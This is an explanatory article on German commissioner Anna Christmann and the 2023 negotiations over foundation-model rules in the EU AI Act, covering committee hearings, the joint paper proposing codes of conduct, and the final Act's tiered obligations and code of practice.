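# Anna Christmann on the EU AI Act and the regulation of foundation models

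## Christmann's office and the state of the AI Act talks in autumn 2023

Anna Christmann, a German Green politician, sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From 2022 she was also the commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups at the Economics Ministry, under the Green minister Robert Habeck. As commissioner, she answered questions in parliament about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, while the EU was still negotiating its text. One of the hardest unresolved questions in autumn 2023 was what the law should require of companies that build foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Germany, France and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these companies instead of binding rules. Christmann was partly responsible for explaining the German position.

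In *Bewerbung*, her application for a place on the Greens' list for the next election, Christmann (2024) writes that she spent four years at the science ministry of Baden-Württemberg before entering the Bundestag, and sat on its study commission on AI from 2018 to 2020. Alongside the start-up post, she was the government's coordinator for aerospace.

In October 2023, Christmann took on a third role when UN Secretary-General António Guterres named her to his new advisory body on AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives her title as aerospace coordinator and does not mention the start-up post. The list also includes Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, whose government was then chairing the AI Act talks for the member states. According to the sustainable-development institute IISD, the 39 members served in a personal capacity.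 Christmann represented her ministry, however, when she appeared in the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs.

### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for and sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. On its page *AI Act*, the European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. The law bans uses at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

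The next category is high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. An employer may let such a program decide which applications a human reads, and a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out whether the program treated them unfairly. High-risk uses are therefore legal only if the maker of the system assesses and reduces the risks, documents how the system works and makes human oversight possible. In most cases the maker also checks its own compliance. On 15 November 2023, Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party asked in committee whether the government still opposed compulsory safety tests by outside bodies before a high-risk system goes on sale. Christmann replied that it did and called this the basic principle of the Act, according to the session transcript, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023).

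Below the high-risk level, the law mostly requires transparency, so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine or when a lifelike video is artificial. A spam filter falls into the lowest level, which has no special requirements.

This design comes from product-safety law. The Left complained in committee that the government cared more about the internal market than about fundamental rights or the environment. Christmann replied that the Act is a product regulation and therefore focuses on product and economic questions, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). That is a fair description of the law's structure, but the structure leaves open how strict the requirements should be. In May 2026 EU governments and lawmakers provisionally agreed to delay the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to VOV World's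 *EU countries reach preliminary agreement on eased AI regulations*.

### Why foundation models fit badly

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The final Act calls roughly the same thing a general-purpose AI model. The lawyer Innocenzo Genna gives OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA as examples and distinguishes them from ChatGPT and Bard, the applications that run on them. In *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, Genna (2024) compares a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which one company supplies and others build into what they sell.

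A law that classifies AI systems by use has no obvious place for a foundation model. If one firm builds a CV sorter on a model and another uses the same model to suggest holiday itineraries, only the CV sorter is high-risk. The model itself belongs to neither class, and its developer may know nothing about either product.

In August 2023, the German government rejected one solution, which was to treat every such model as high-risk. In a written answer to the Left party, sent on its behalf by the Economics Ministry, it argued that generative AI has uses in many fields, so a blanket high-risk label would not be appropriate (Bundestag, *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*, 2023). In the example above, the label would place burdens on the holiday planner's supplier that are justified only for the CV sorter.

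The other option is to regulate only the finished application. The objection is that some flaws arise during the model's development, and the downstream firm cannot correct them. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argues that without duties for the developer, a start-up could be legally responsible for defects in a model it did not build and may be unable to repair. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) added that model developers often have more bargaining power in contracts, so a small customer cannot simply demand the information it needs.

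Both objections seem right. The maker of the CV sorter knows what it is used for, and the developer of the model knows the training data and test results. Under almost any version of the law, the developer has to give the maker some information, which helps explain why transparency was the least disputed part of the foundation-model talks.

### The positions up to October 2023

The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not specifically address foundation models. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half later, when the member states were close to agreeing their own version.

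The Council, which represents the member states, adopted that version unanimously on 6 December 2022. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Czech presidency had proposed during the preparations that general-purpose AI with high-risk uses should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. In a later Bundestag motion, the conservative CDU/CSU described the adopted text as keeping generative AI largely out of the Act until the Commission had carried out an impact assessment and a consultation. Germany voted for the text but attached a statement that it still saw room for improvement.

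The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text and gave developers duties regardless of the eventual use's risk class. They would have to register their models in an EU database and disclose, among other things, the computing power used in training and the model's capabilities, limits, foreseeable risks and results on standard tests. Parliament also wanted developers of generative AI to be open about copyrighted training material. In August, the German government said it was still coordinating its view when asked whether it supported that demand.

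Parliament and Council were therefore far apart when they began to negotiate, though their different legal definitions made it hard to say how far, as Genna points out. The compromise that emerged in October was to divide the models into tiers. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) gives a second-hand account of the two tiers the Commission suggested on 2 and 3 October, with good practice such as documentation and testing for foundation models in general and further obligations for some. Spain, which held the Council presidency, sent the member states a paper with its own version on 17 October, according to the news site Euractiv.

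The fullest description of the Spanish plan comes from its critics. On 24 October the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, published a statement with three firms, one of them the German model developer Aleph Alpha. As they summarise it in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the plan had three parts:

- All foundation models would carry transparency duties: documentation of the model and its training, evaluation on benchmarks, and the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
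- "Very capable" foundation models would face additional requirements, including red-teaming by approved outside testers. The amount of computation used in training would decide which models counted.
- Widely used general-purpose AI systems would form a group of their own, defined by their number of business or private users.

Because the last group consists of systems, accounts that look only at foundation models usually speak of two tiers.

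The companies objected above all to the computation threshold. They argued that the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is no measure of its danger, and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. The second argument is strong. The first is right in that the number is little help in predicting what customers will do with a model. But it goes too far where the companies deny any link between computation and capability, since models trained with more computation have on the whole been more capable. The companies also complained that the duties were vague and would raise costs and delay products.

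In their counter-proposal, which is more surprising than their complaints, the companies accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those who kept their models closed would also face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. So in late October 2023 a leading German developer had signed a plan with binding legal duties at the level of the model. The companies wanted the rules to be stricter for closed models than for open ones, which would have suited firms that expected to compete by being open.

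Transparency was common ground between Parliament and Spain too. The disagreement was over what to ask beyond it, and of which developers.

### The trilogue and 6 December

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle most EU laws in trilogues, closed meetings where they turn their separate positions into one text. The country that holds the Council's rotating six-month presidency negotiates for all the member states. Before each round it has to find out what the other governments will accept, which was the purpose of Spain's October paper. Between rounds, officials work on the wording at technical meetings. Governments have to react quickly, and the German government told the Left in August that it decided its view on possible compromises at short notice, as they came up in the Council. It also said it was still examining what to require of generative AI, which means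 its November position was partly new.

A deal between the negotiators becomes law only if the member states' ambassadors and then the full Parliament approve it. Genna notes that four states may be enough to block a text in the Council. Because France, Germany and Italy have large populations, they needed only one more state to do so, and Spain could not ignore them.

By July 2023 the negotiators had agreed on less controversial subjects, such as the duties of companies that provide or use high-risk systems. At the trilogue of 24 October they settled how to classify high-risk uses and made progress on foundation models, but did not substantially discuss the bans or police use, according to IAPP's *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023). DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reported that a deal on tiered rules for these models seemed close. On 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission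 alone should investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model developers, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports. A week later, several governments, including the French and German, had come out against stricter rules for "high-impact" models, which put the tiered rules at risk, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

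The next trilogue was due on 6 December, and the negotiators hoped it would be the last. Spain's presidency ended with the year, and Belgium would then have little time before the European elections of June 2024. If the law was still unfinished after the elections, a new Parliament would have to decide whether to take it up. Christmann named the date herself on 8 November and told the committee that the government had a strong interest in finishing within the current Parliament's term to provide legal certainty. Germany thus wanted a quick agreement but opposed the compromise that had seemed most likely to produce one. Ten days after that session, it circulated a joint paper with France and Italy.

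### The record of her views

The transcripts of two public committee sessions, on 8 and 15 November 2023, are the best evidence of what Christmann said about foundation models. Both sessions were short and left her little time to explain her reasoning. On 8 November each party group had three minutes, and Christmann had two minutes at the end to answer the remaining questions. On general-purpose models she said only that others had already mentioned the government's position. A week later each group had two rounds of three minutes, including her answers.

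She also spoke for the government. Both transcripts list her as a deputy member of the committee for the Greens, but the chair introduced her as the ministry's commissioner, and the ministry's abbreviation appears beside her name whenever she speaks. When Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked how she envisaged regulating foundation models, she began with "the position of the federal government". Joana Cotar, who belonged to no party group, cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were endangering the Act to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that the government wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, and that this was its position "and no other". An official from another ministry told the same session that the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation.

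These answers show what Christmann was prepared to defend in public and the reasons she gave, but not whether she had helped shape the position or argued against parts of it inside the government. Some of the reasoning predated the sessions. The written answer of August 2023 already included a call for requirements that were proportionate, workable along the supply chain and would not discourage European developers. When Christmann stressed good conditions for European developers in November, she was repeating an agreed line that she may well have believed in.

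Speeches and press remarks need the same care, because a member of parliament can speak for herself in a way that a ministry's commissioner cannot. *Anna Christmann*, her later biography for Berlin Science Week, gives her a modest role, stating that she "participated in European regulation debates" on technology such as the AI Act. She clearly speaks for herself in her application of December 2024, where she calls the combination of AI and climate protection a key to Europe's strength. She wants the Greens to press for energy-efficient data centres and to limit the danger that AI-made disinformation poses to democracy. The application mentions neither the AI Act nor foundation models.

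## Codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and what became law

On 15 November 2023, three days before the joint paper, Reinhard Brandl asked Christmann in committee how the government wanted to regulate foundation models so that firms could still develop and run them in Europe. According to the Bundestag transcript, she replied that the law should distinguish between developing a model and applying it. Developers would face rules on transparency and some initial general information, while the core of the Act would deal with applications. She added that Parliament's proposals pointed in a similar direction and that everyone agreed that transparency rules were needed.

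Under this approach, the firm that sells a CV sorter must meet the high-risk obligations, while the developer of the underlying model only has to explain what the model is and what it can do.

Christmann spoke of "regulation" and "transparency rules" for developers but did not mention codes of conduct or a first phase without sanctions. Her answer is also consistent with a short list of binding duties, which would be closer to Parliament's position than what Germany signed three days later. She may have left out the codes because the three governments had not yet settled them, or because she had little time.

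Two of her remarks from the session of 8 November come closer to the joint paper, which relies on both standards and the work of the G7. According to the Bundestag transcript, she told Barbara Benkstein of the AfD that some of the points under negotiation were better suited to technical standards than to the Act. At the end she said that the Act could not regulate everything and that global processes mattered too.

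A search found no press remarks by Christmann on the joint paper. A Reuters report, published by Euronews as *EU AI Act* (2023), quotes the digital minister, Volker Wissing, and Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Christmann's ministry.

### What the joint paper proposed

In a short list of points titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany welcomed the Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. In the meantime, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI.

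The mandatory part was a model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments' examples, taken from existing industry practice, were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security. The governments left the details to best practice among developers, so developers would have had a large say in how much a card revealed.

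The governments wrote that an AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check how developers used the cards. They did not say whether the body could demand documents or test a model itself. Without such powers, it could notice that a card lacked a bias study but could hardly tell whether the results in a card were correct.

Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish any suspected violation for transparency. Bad publicity harms a firm that sells to banks or ministries. But the system relied on customers noticing a fault and being willing to report a supplier they depended on.

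There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could add them later if several conditions were met:

- An observation period of defined length had passed. The governments did not propose a length.
- Companies or others had repeatedly observed and reported breaches of the transparency requirements.
- The developers had not corrected them.
- An analysis and impact assessment had examined the failures and how best to address them.

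These conditions cover only transparency, although the governments also wanted the codes to protect models against abuse. A developer could have published an accurate card for a badly secured model without triggering them. The sanctions system did not yet exist, so the EU would probably have needed new legislation to create it.

The main reason for starting without sanctions was that nobody had tried such rules before. Brantner told Reuters that the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area where the technology and the law were still undefined. That is a good argument for a trial period, but a weaker one for a trial period that ends only if regulators can document repeated failures.

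The governments also rejected a two-tier system but did not explain why in the paper. According to a Reuters report published by Euronews, they wanted the same rules for everyone because customers might trust smaller European providers less if the code bound only the largest providers, which are mostly American.

Parliament reacted badly to the paper. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn and judged that a compromise based on tiers was becoming less likely.

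### Does the risk lie in the use?

The proposal rests on the claim that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". This is a stronger form of Christmann's distinction. She had separated development from application to give each its own rules, whereas the joint paper locates the risk only in application.

The claim has considerable merit because an error in the CV sorter does far more damage than one in the holiday planner. In October, Google (2023) had similarly proposed limiting the rules for general-purpose AI to systems used in high-risk applications. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), published after the joint paper, the German digital industry association Bitkom also urged the EU to keep to its risk-based approach.

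Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argued against it at Science Media Center Germany's press briefing of 7 December 2023. She compared a flawed model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. Every household could be forced to install a filter, but she thought it made more sense to clean up the spring as well. If a model has learned from its training data to rate women's CVs lower, every recruitment product built on it may inherit the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* adds that product developers cannot do all the necessary testing themselves, because some of it requires work on the model.

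The joint paper itself partly supports this view. Bias studies and red-teaming are ways of finding faults in a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. If all the risk lay in the application, there would be little reason to put the results on a model card. How much harm a fault causes still depends on how the model is used.

Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the claim. At the Science Media Center briefing, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, mentioned malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. Rules for high-risk applications bind companies that sell or use certain products, but do little about someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a computer virus. The developer can test for this and train the model to refuse, and the three governments accepted this when they asked for security against abuse. So they disagreed with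 Parliament less about whether developers had a role in preventing misuse than about whether the law should require them to take it on.

Wachter went further, arguing that if developers cannot foresee what people will do with their models, the technology is high-risk by definition. This does not follow, since most unforeseen uses will be harmless. Her argument does support a narrower duty to test for faults and dangerous abilities that matter across many uses.

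### The objections to self-regulation

Hacker's main objection was that a firm can leave a voluntary code, and that regulators then have no way to act against its models. He gave the example of Elon Musk's Twitter, which had withdrawn from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023.

Whether Hacker's objection applies to the joint paper depends on what "mandatory" meant. Reuters described the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that signed up, in which case Hacker is right. The paper calls the model card mandatory, but it also refers to Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. The governments could have replied that no developer would be allowed to opt out of the card and that developers who ignored it would face sanctions. That would answer the objection in principle, but in practice a developer could still have ignored the code for years with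 no consequence beyond bad publicity.

Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asks how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement. He overstates his case when he writes that the proposal contained no external check, because it provided for a governance body and possible sanctions. But both were optional, so his question is still valid.

He also quotes a letter that AI experts sent to the German government on 28 November. They warned that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure" if it did not cover foundation models. The three governments could answer that they wanted the Act to pass and were not dropping foundation models, since every developer would have to provide a model card. Still, the danger was real, because little time was left to find a new compromise.

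Another group of experts had made a fuller argument in a letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz two days earlier. The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) calls codes of conduct insufficient "even when mandatory". It objects that nobody knows who will monitor the codes, that each company may write its own rules, and that careless firms save money at the expense of careful ones. The governance body and common guidelines would have partly met the first two objections. The joint paper does not adequately address the third, because a careful firm would pay for its tests from the start, while a careless one would risk a fine only much later, if ever.

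Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, as Table.Media's *Data protection authorities call for regulation of basic models* (2023) reported on 30 November.

### The compromise of December 2023

By then the Commission had proposed a compromise between the joint paper and Parliament's demand for duties on every developer, according to the German AI Association (2023). The trilogue began on 6 December, and the negotiators had a deal on foundation models within a day. Hacker thought the deal followed a Spanish draft of 28 November, and he welcomed the defeat of what he called the three governments' fundamental opposition. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

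The Act that came into force in 2024 contains binding duties for the developers of all general-purpose AI models. They must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- provide information to firms that build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

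The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. This is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. Developers of models that pose it must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

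The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to Hacker, Spain originally planned a threshold of 10^26. He preferred 10^24 because he believed the higher figure would miss even GPT-4. He also found the duties for ordinary models too weak and wanted them to include cybersecurity and measures against misuse.

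### Two models under three sets of rules

A common rule of thumb gives the training computation of a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

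Suppose a developer trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each. The first has 70 billion parameters:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The second has 400 billion parameters:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The smaller model is below the threshold of 10^25 and the larger one is above it. If both generate text and neither has an open-source licence, their developer would owe the following:

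| Rules | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Registration, reduction of foreseeable risks, disclosure of computing power, capabilities, limits and test results, information on copyrighted training material | The same | Fines |
| Joint paper, November 2023 | A model card | The same | Publicity, but no sanctions at first |
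| Final AI Act | Documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, public summary of training content | All of these, plus notice to the Commission, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Fines |

Parliament and the governments of Germany, France and Italy all treated the two models alike, but Parliament and the three governments differed over how much to demand and whether to enforce it. Only the final Act separates the models, using the two-tier approach that the three governments had opposed. The smaller model's duties are still fairly close to what Christmann described in committee, with the emphasis on transparency.

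The example also shows how much the classification depends on the threshold. At Spain's original figure neither model would have counted as a systemic risk, and at Hacker's both would have. The smaller model would also exceed the current threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The threshold is easy to apply, but the Act uses it as a presumption because training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

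### From code of conduct to code of practice

The three governments lost on binding duties, sanctions and tiers. Their most visible legacy is probably the code of practice. Neither Parliament nor the Council had included such codes in its own text. They appeared during the trilogue, which left no public record, and seem to derive from the joint paper. Google had already recommended in October 2023 that the Commission establish a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

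The joint paper of November proposed codes instead of legal duties. In the final law, a code of practice is one way of meeting duties that apply anyway. A developer may refuse to sign, but it then has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This largely answers Hacker's objection, because a firm that leaves the code loses a convenient way to prove compliance but keeps all its obligations. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

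The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Thirteen independent experts had drafted it in consultation with developers, researchers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form, which resembles the model card. The main difference is that developers prepare the form for authorities and customers and do not have to publish it.

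Self-regulation remained part of the binding law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that providers keep much discretion over how they carry out their obligations.

Twenty-six companies signed at first. A later revision of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the European developers most often mentioned in the 2023 dispute, signed too. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Hacker had worried about refusals like Meta's, but Meta must still meet all of the final Act's requirements for its models.

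It is less clear that signing makes developers more open. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories scored 27.6 on average for transparency and the others 26.3. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. These results do not measure compliance, since much of the documentation under the code never becomes public, but they offer little evidence so far that the code has given the public more information about these models.

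The code contains no penalties. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that fines come only from the Act, though the Commission may consider a developer's adherence to the code when it sets the amount. A firm that builds on another company's model, such as the maker of the CV sorter, must meet its own duties even if the model's developer has signed the code.

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The year in between resembled the observation period in the joint paper, but the law set its end date in advance, and enforcement did not depend on proof of repeated breaches.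 Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

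## Where the German coalition disagreed

In 2023 Germany had a coalition government of the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). Habeck's Economics Ministry and the Justice Ministry under Marco Buschmann of the FDP shared the lead on the AI Act. The Digital Ministry under Volker Wissing, also of the FDP, led on AI in the G7 and G20, including on the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

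Other ministries could add their own demands. According to the Bundestag transcript of 15 November 2023, a Labour Ministry official told the committee that Germany's negotiating instructions had for months included an opening clause for labour law, and that the government was united on it. The ministries had to agree on one vote on the Act as a whole. When its coalition cannot agree, Germany usually abstains in the Council, which has much the same effect as voting no.

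### One voice

At the same session, Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU asked which ministry led in which international forum. Benjamin Brake, a head of department at the Digital Ministry, explained the division of work and said that the government presented a common position on AI regulation.

There was some evidence that the government was united. Christmann and the Digital Ministry's representatives both reported that, at the British AI safety summit two weeks earlier, their ministers had pressed for more attention to the opportunities of AI. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP praised the government for being clear and united on the point. A Justice Ministry official later told the committee that the whole government had agreed the joint paper and that no single ministry had written it.

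The opposition CDU/CSU was less convinced. In a motion that the committee rejected that day, it urged the government to agree on a position and warned that differing views inside the government could weaken Germany further. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) shows that the CDU/CSU also counted the Digital Ministry as a third lead ministry, which contradicts Brake's account. An opposition motion is weak evidence of a split, but Christmann had said a week earlier that the government was still working out its view on one form of facial recognition.

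Brake's claim was therefore accurate for foundation models, because the ministries had agreed on a position on them. That agreement did not mean they would all accept the same compromise, and by January they could not agree on whether to approve the Act.

### The parties on foundation models

On 8 November the committee debated a motion by the Left to classify all foundation models as high-risk. Every other party group voted against it. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU argued that the classification had to depend on the specific use, and Tabea Rößner of the Greens said the Left's demand went too far. But the coalition parties disagreed about what to do instead.

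Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP feared that the Left's plan would drive development of foundation models out of Europe. According to the Bundestag transcript, he thanked the government, "here Anna Christmann", for addressing them in the German position. He wanted a reasonable legal framework without over-regulation and called the G7 code the step that really mattered.

Rößner instead supported the Greens in the European Parliament. She said they had made very good proposals for a risk-based approach like that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She also agreed with them on copyright and wanted a balanced, more flexible solution for foundation models that could adapt to future developments. She did not explain the comparison with the Digital Services Act, but that law places its heaviest duties on the largest platforms, which is closer to the tiered rules Spain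 had proposed than to the single set of rules in the joint paper.

Parsa Marvi of the SPD supported Parliament's demand for copyright protection in the AI Act itself, including public information about the protected works used in training. When Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked about copyright, Christmann replied that the government regarded it as separate from the Act. She pointed to the 2026 review of the EU's copyright directive, but added that copyright questions required transparency, balanced against what was feasible. She and Marvi thus differed more over where to put the rules than over whether developers should disclose anything. The final Act included copyright rules, as Marvi had wanted.

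FDP politician Funke-Kaiser thanked Christmann for a position that her own party's speaker did not fully share. On 8 November the two women still differed only to a limited extent, since both opposed a blanket high-risk label. The gap widened with the joint paper, which rejected the binding duties that Parliament had demanded. No Green member asked Christmann about the government's line on foundation models in either session. Funke-Kaiser's thanks show that the FDP liked that line, but he was thanking her as the government's representative, so they are not evidence of her own opinion.

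The FDP was also close to the CDU/CSU on the economics. On 15 November, Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the committee that 73 percent of models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. He thought the question was less how to regulate Europe's few models than how to get more of them. Mordhorst agreed with many points in the CDU/CSU's motion but voted against it because it neglected civil rights, which he called the great dividing line between the two parties.

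### Facial recognition

The second dispute centred on civil rights. Police can use facial recognition in real time, to identify people as they walk past a camera, or afterwards, to search recordings. In the German debate, searching recordings was called "retrograde" identification.

On 8 November Christmann had to answer for the government on both real-time and later identification, because the Justice Ministry's representative was ill. She said that EU law must rule out real-time identification in public spaces. The government's view on later identification was more nuanced, and it was still settling its position, partly because that depended on the trilogue. It wanted to balance necessary bans with what investigators needed to analyse evidence. She added that Germany was closer to Parliament on some of these points than other member states.

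Petra Sitte of the Left objected that later biometric identification would indirectly allow blanket surveillance, contrary to the coalition agreement. The 2021 agreement said that EU law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, and it did not limit this to real-time recognition, so Sitte had a good case on the wording. Christmann did not mention the agreement in her reply.

A week afterwards Anke Domscheit-Berg, also of the Left, asked whether "later" began after a minute, half an hour or a day. Malte Büttner of the Justice Ministry replied that it began once the recording was complete. She objected that this could be a second later. Büttner answered that treating each frame as a finished recording in order to identify everybody in it would still be real-time identification.

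Armand Zorn of the SPD was not satisfied either and asked for a clear legal boundary. Christmann said the decisive difference was the reason for the search. In her account, real-time identification meant mass surveillance without a specific cause, whereas the police would analyse a recording only for a particular criminal investigation. Zorn then asked twice whether the police would also need a judge's order. Christmann did not answer that part of the question, but Büttner later said that German law would require one, depending on how serious the intrusion was.

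In Domscheit-Berg's example of why the order matters, cameras would record every demonstration and market square, and the police would run their database of offenders over the footage the next day. They would have a specific cause, since they would be looking for particular people, but the state would first have to store the footage, and the software would have to examine the faces of everyone who was there. Christmann's criterion limits whom the police may look for, but not how many innocent people they scan to find them. Büttner conceded that the Act could not fully prevent this, since it did not regulate video surveillance itself.

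The coalition parties were closer to one another on facial recognition than on foundation models. Rößner wanted to ban it in public spaces, Zorn pressed for safeguards, and Mordhorst criticised the CDU/CSU for paying too little attention to the subject.

### The session of 13 December

The committee discussed the deal on the Act five days after negotiators reached it in Brussels. The Economics Ministry sent Franziska Brantner. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) lists Christmann only as a deputy committee member and records no contribution from her, so others gave the government's verdict on the deal.

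Brantner's verdict was positive, but cautious because the ministries did not yet have the full text. She welcomed the exemption for research and development, the test spaces for new products and the transparency duties, which would give smaller firms the information they needed from model developers. She said the government had feared worse, and that the outcome on both foundation models and biometrics was very close to what Germany had proposed.

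Brantner was right that Germany had never asked to leave foundation models out of the Act. But she overstated Germany's influence when she described the codes of practice for models without systemic risk as essentially the German proposal, because the deal contained the tiers and binding duties that the joint paper had opposed. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry made the more defensible claim that the initiative had led to lighter rules in one area than Parliament had originally planned.

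Germany had not obtained the ban it wanted on real-time facial recognition. Meyer-Cabri explained that there was no majority for a strict ban in the Council, and that France in particular had been worried about security at the Olympic Games. As he understood the deal, police could use the technology only for serious crimes, to find a specific person, and with a judge's approval. Member states did not have to allow it at all and could probably set stricter limits. Domscheit-Berg, who by then sat without a party group, asked whether Germany would do so. Brantner said it was too early to tell.

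Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called the deal the "worst of both worlds", saying it combined an infrastructure for facial recognition with red tape for foundation models. Brandl asked which ministry had written the joint paper. Brantner replied that it came out of a meeting of the three countries' economics ministers in Rome, and that the German ministries had then worked on it together. When Brandl remarked that most of the paper had not made it into the deal, she said it had made a very noticeable difference compared with Parliament's and the Council's starting positions.

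Wissing appeared before the committee after this discussion and was more reserved. He supported a European solution but did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. He preferred to regulate applications because, he said, nobody could foresee the effects of rules for a technology that changed so quickly, and developers might leave if the rules soon became outdated. He would not give a final judgement before seeing the text, but denied that he wanted to reject the compromise.

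Brandl told Wissing that he liked this position but saw no sign that it had influenced the negotiations. The Digital Ministry had not taken part in the committee's discussion of the Act earlier that afternoon. Wissing said this was a particularly unsuitable example of poor coordination, since he had proposed the G7 code himself and the government had always agreed on its positions quickly.

Wissing had clearly influenced the German position, since the joint paper adopted his view that the law should regulate applications, and it relied on the G7 process. But that position had largely lost in Brussels, and the two lead ministries were more willing than he was to accept the result.

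### Germany's approval in early 2024

The probable final text leaked on 22 January. At a press briefing three days later, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the moderator said the text partly loosened the limits on facial recognition announced in December. Philipp Hacker welcomed the text overall but found its rules on identifying people later from recordings much too weak. He feared that authorities could wait a few days and then misuse recordings for political purposes, a concern similar to Domscheit-Berg's.

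Facial recognition was not the main obstacle in Berlin. The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, but the FDP, especially Wissing's ministry, resisted it. The Chancellery stepped in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). The government had to decide quickly because the member states' ambassadors were due to vote on 2 February.

Wissing could not count on the whole AI industry for support. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI in a statement of 26 January, but asked whether the Act's failure would do more damage. The European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies that wanted to use AI in their products uncertain for months. This weakened the argument that blocking the Act would help innovation.

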